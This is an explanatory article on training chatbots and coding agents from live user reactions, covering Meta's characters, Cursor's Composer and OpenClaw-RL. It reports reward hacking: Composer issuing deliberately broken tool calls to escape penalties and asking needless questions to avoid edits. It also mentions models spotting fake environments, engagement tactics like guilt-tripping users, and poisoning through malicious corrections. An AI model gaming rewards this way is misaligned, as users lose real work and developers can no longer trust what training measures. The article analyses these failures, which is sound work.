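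Their results don't support that limit very well. V11 and V14 both exceeded it on user prompts and were among the most successful versions, although the researchers write that V13 to V15 all stayed within it. A large gap between the two kinds of prompt looks like a better warning. The gap was 27 points for V12, the version that failed, and no more than 11 for any other version, but one failure isn't enough to set a reliable threshold.

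The feedback loop can also operate within a conversation. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation histories in the training prompts, which contained emojis that the model learned to copy. They now clean up the prompts as well as the reward.

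Other safeguards cap each character's share of the selected conversations at 3% and check whether preferred responses differ from rejected ones in length, formatting or stock phrases. Safety classifiers block unsafe messages, and before release each version must pass automated tests and withstand deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The published measures don't cover whether people who used the characters more were better off.

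### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Composer's main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe further training on real sessions in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They argue that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite well, but that simulating the programmer is much harder. Simulated computers aren't perfect either. Cursor's Federico Cassano mentions in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake.

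In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model). It converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests, including coding tasks from its own engineers' work. If the new checkpoint shows no serious decline, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described weekly updates in 2022, which were unusually frequent at the time.

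Cursor reports these A/B test results for an earlier model, Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

If these are relative changes, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates or margins of error, or explain how Cursor detects dissatisfaction. The shorter delay may have reduced complaints by itself, since even one extra second of delay shortened conversations on Chai.

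Rapid releases make slow effects harder to detect. Meta could observe each version for a week, but Cursor's checkpoints last five hours, so Cursor would need to keep some users on an old checkpoint for comparison. Frequent changes may also annoy people who want a predictable tool. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the agent's quality varied from day to day and suspected that the five-hourly updates were the cause, but said this was a guess.

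### Two ways around Composer's reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt gets −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets no penalty because Cursor throws the example away. Each failure makes real attempts at similar tasks less likely and broken calls more likely, and no example teaches Composer to avoid broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

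The other problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question couldn't. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until that share stabilized. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

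Tab's reward is also zero when it suggests nothing, which makes sense because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug needs an edit, and giving zero for doing nothing lets the model avoid a penalty by not making one.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier in live training but also easier to catch, because real users want their work done. They treat each hack as a bug report on the reward. This is reasonable for faults users notice quickly, but an edit with a security hole might stay in the code for months and count as a success all that time.

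Most of Composer's users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect reactions to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### Splitting a reply into a score and a correction

Cursor describes turning reactions into rewards, which can lose much of the information in a complaint. *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang and colleagues' system for personal agents, keeps both the user's verdict on a response and any correction. A judge model reads the agent's response and the user's next message, then scores the response +1, 0 or −1. If it finds a useful correction in the message, it also writes a hint of one to three sentences.

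| User's reply to the peppers | Score | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| "I said twenty minutes" | −1 | Choose a dish that takes under twenty minutes, including baking |
| "Perfect, thanks" | +1 | None |
| "What's the capital of Peru?" | 0 | None |

The score and the hint enter one training update through a combined loss:

L = w₁L(score) + w₂L(hint)

Both weights are 1 by default. The score makes the whole response more or less likely. The hint works through self-distillation, but the model sees the judge's hint rather than the user's actual message, as it did in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues. If there is no hint, only the score counts. A response with no hint and a score of zero is left out.

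Hints can change some probabilities greatly, so Wang and colleagues cap the change in log probability at 1 in either direction. In the "water is wet" example, the comma's −3.00 would become −1. The judge also writes three possible hints, and the system uses the one that least changes the model's most likely words. This makes training more stable, but it could favor a vague hint over one that identifies a serious mistake.

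In the tests of personal agents, Qwen3-32B simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working on school math problems. The student wanted answers that didn't look AI-generated, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to meet the user's preference three times in a row.

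| Method | Three users share a model | Separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored memories, Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Stored memories, Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the score and the hint worked better than using either alone. But with one user per model, training was no faster than storing notes about the user's preferences and adding them to later prompts. Notes are also easier to inspect and delete, though they make every prompt longer. Training had an advantage only when the three users shared a model. Their preferences didn't directly conflict, so the result might have been different if one user had wanted long answers and another short ones.

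The agent could also pass the tests without assessing the math correctly. A grading response counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and a comment counted as friendly if it used phrases such as "well done!"

Real users' reactions would be harder to interpret. Under the judge's instructions, any request for a change counts as negative and moving on counts as a sign of success. But most users of Chirpy Cardinal didn't complain about its errors, so an agent trained this way could receive positive scores for many bad responses. Wang and colleagues also warn that malicious corrections could poison a model and that a personal model might reveal private information. Their system updates after 16 examples, so one person could supply all the examples for an update.

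Cursor later used hints in a similar way. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint where the agent went wrong, such as a list of available tools after it tried to use one that didn't exist. Cursor doesn't describe taking these hints from users' messages.

### When the same reply means success or failure

Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix and replies to three attempts with "That didn't work", "Still broken" and "Finally, thanks". Under Meta's continuation signal, all three attempts would count as successes if each reply came within ten minutes. Cursor would presumably count the first two replies as dissatisfied follow-ups. Each product can score better on its own measure without helping the user.

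| Product | Desired result | A way to get it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's characters | More days of use and more messages | Make people feel guilty about leaving |
| Cursor's Composer | Fewer complaints and more lasting edits | Avoid difficult edits |
| *OpenClaw-RL* | Replies that the judge scores as positive | Give confident answers whose errors users won't notice |

Composer could get fewer complaints and more lasting edits by attempting only easy work. Users usually answer a needless question instead of complaining about it, and simple edits are more likely to stay in the code. The A/B results would be more convincing if they included the share of requests that Composer completed.

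The choice of reward signal affects how often a chatbot asks clarifying questions. BlenderBot asked more questions when Meta selected responses likely to get replies. Meta's thumbs-up classifier discouraged clarifying questions, while Composer's edit reward encouraged too many. None of these signals measured whether a question was necessary.

A developer can look for a second measure that would get worse if the model took a shortcut. For Composer, the falling edit rate revealed the needless questions. Meta could ask a random sample of people who had used its characters, including some who had stopped, whether they were glad they had spent the time.
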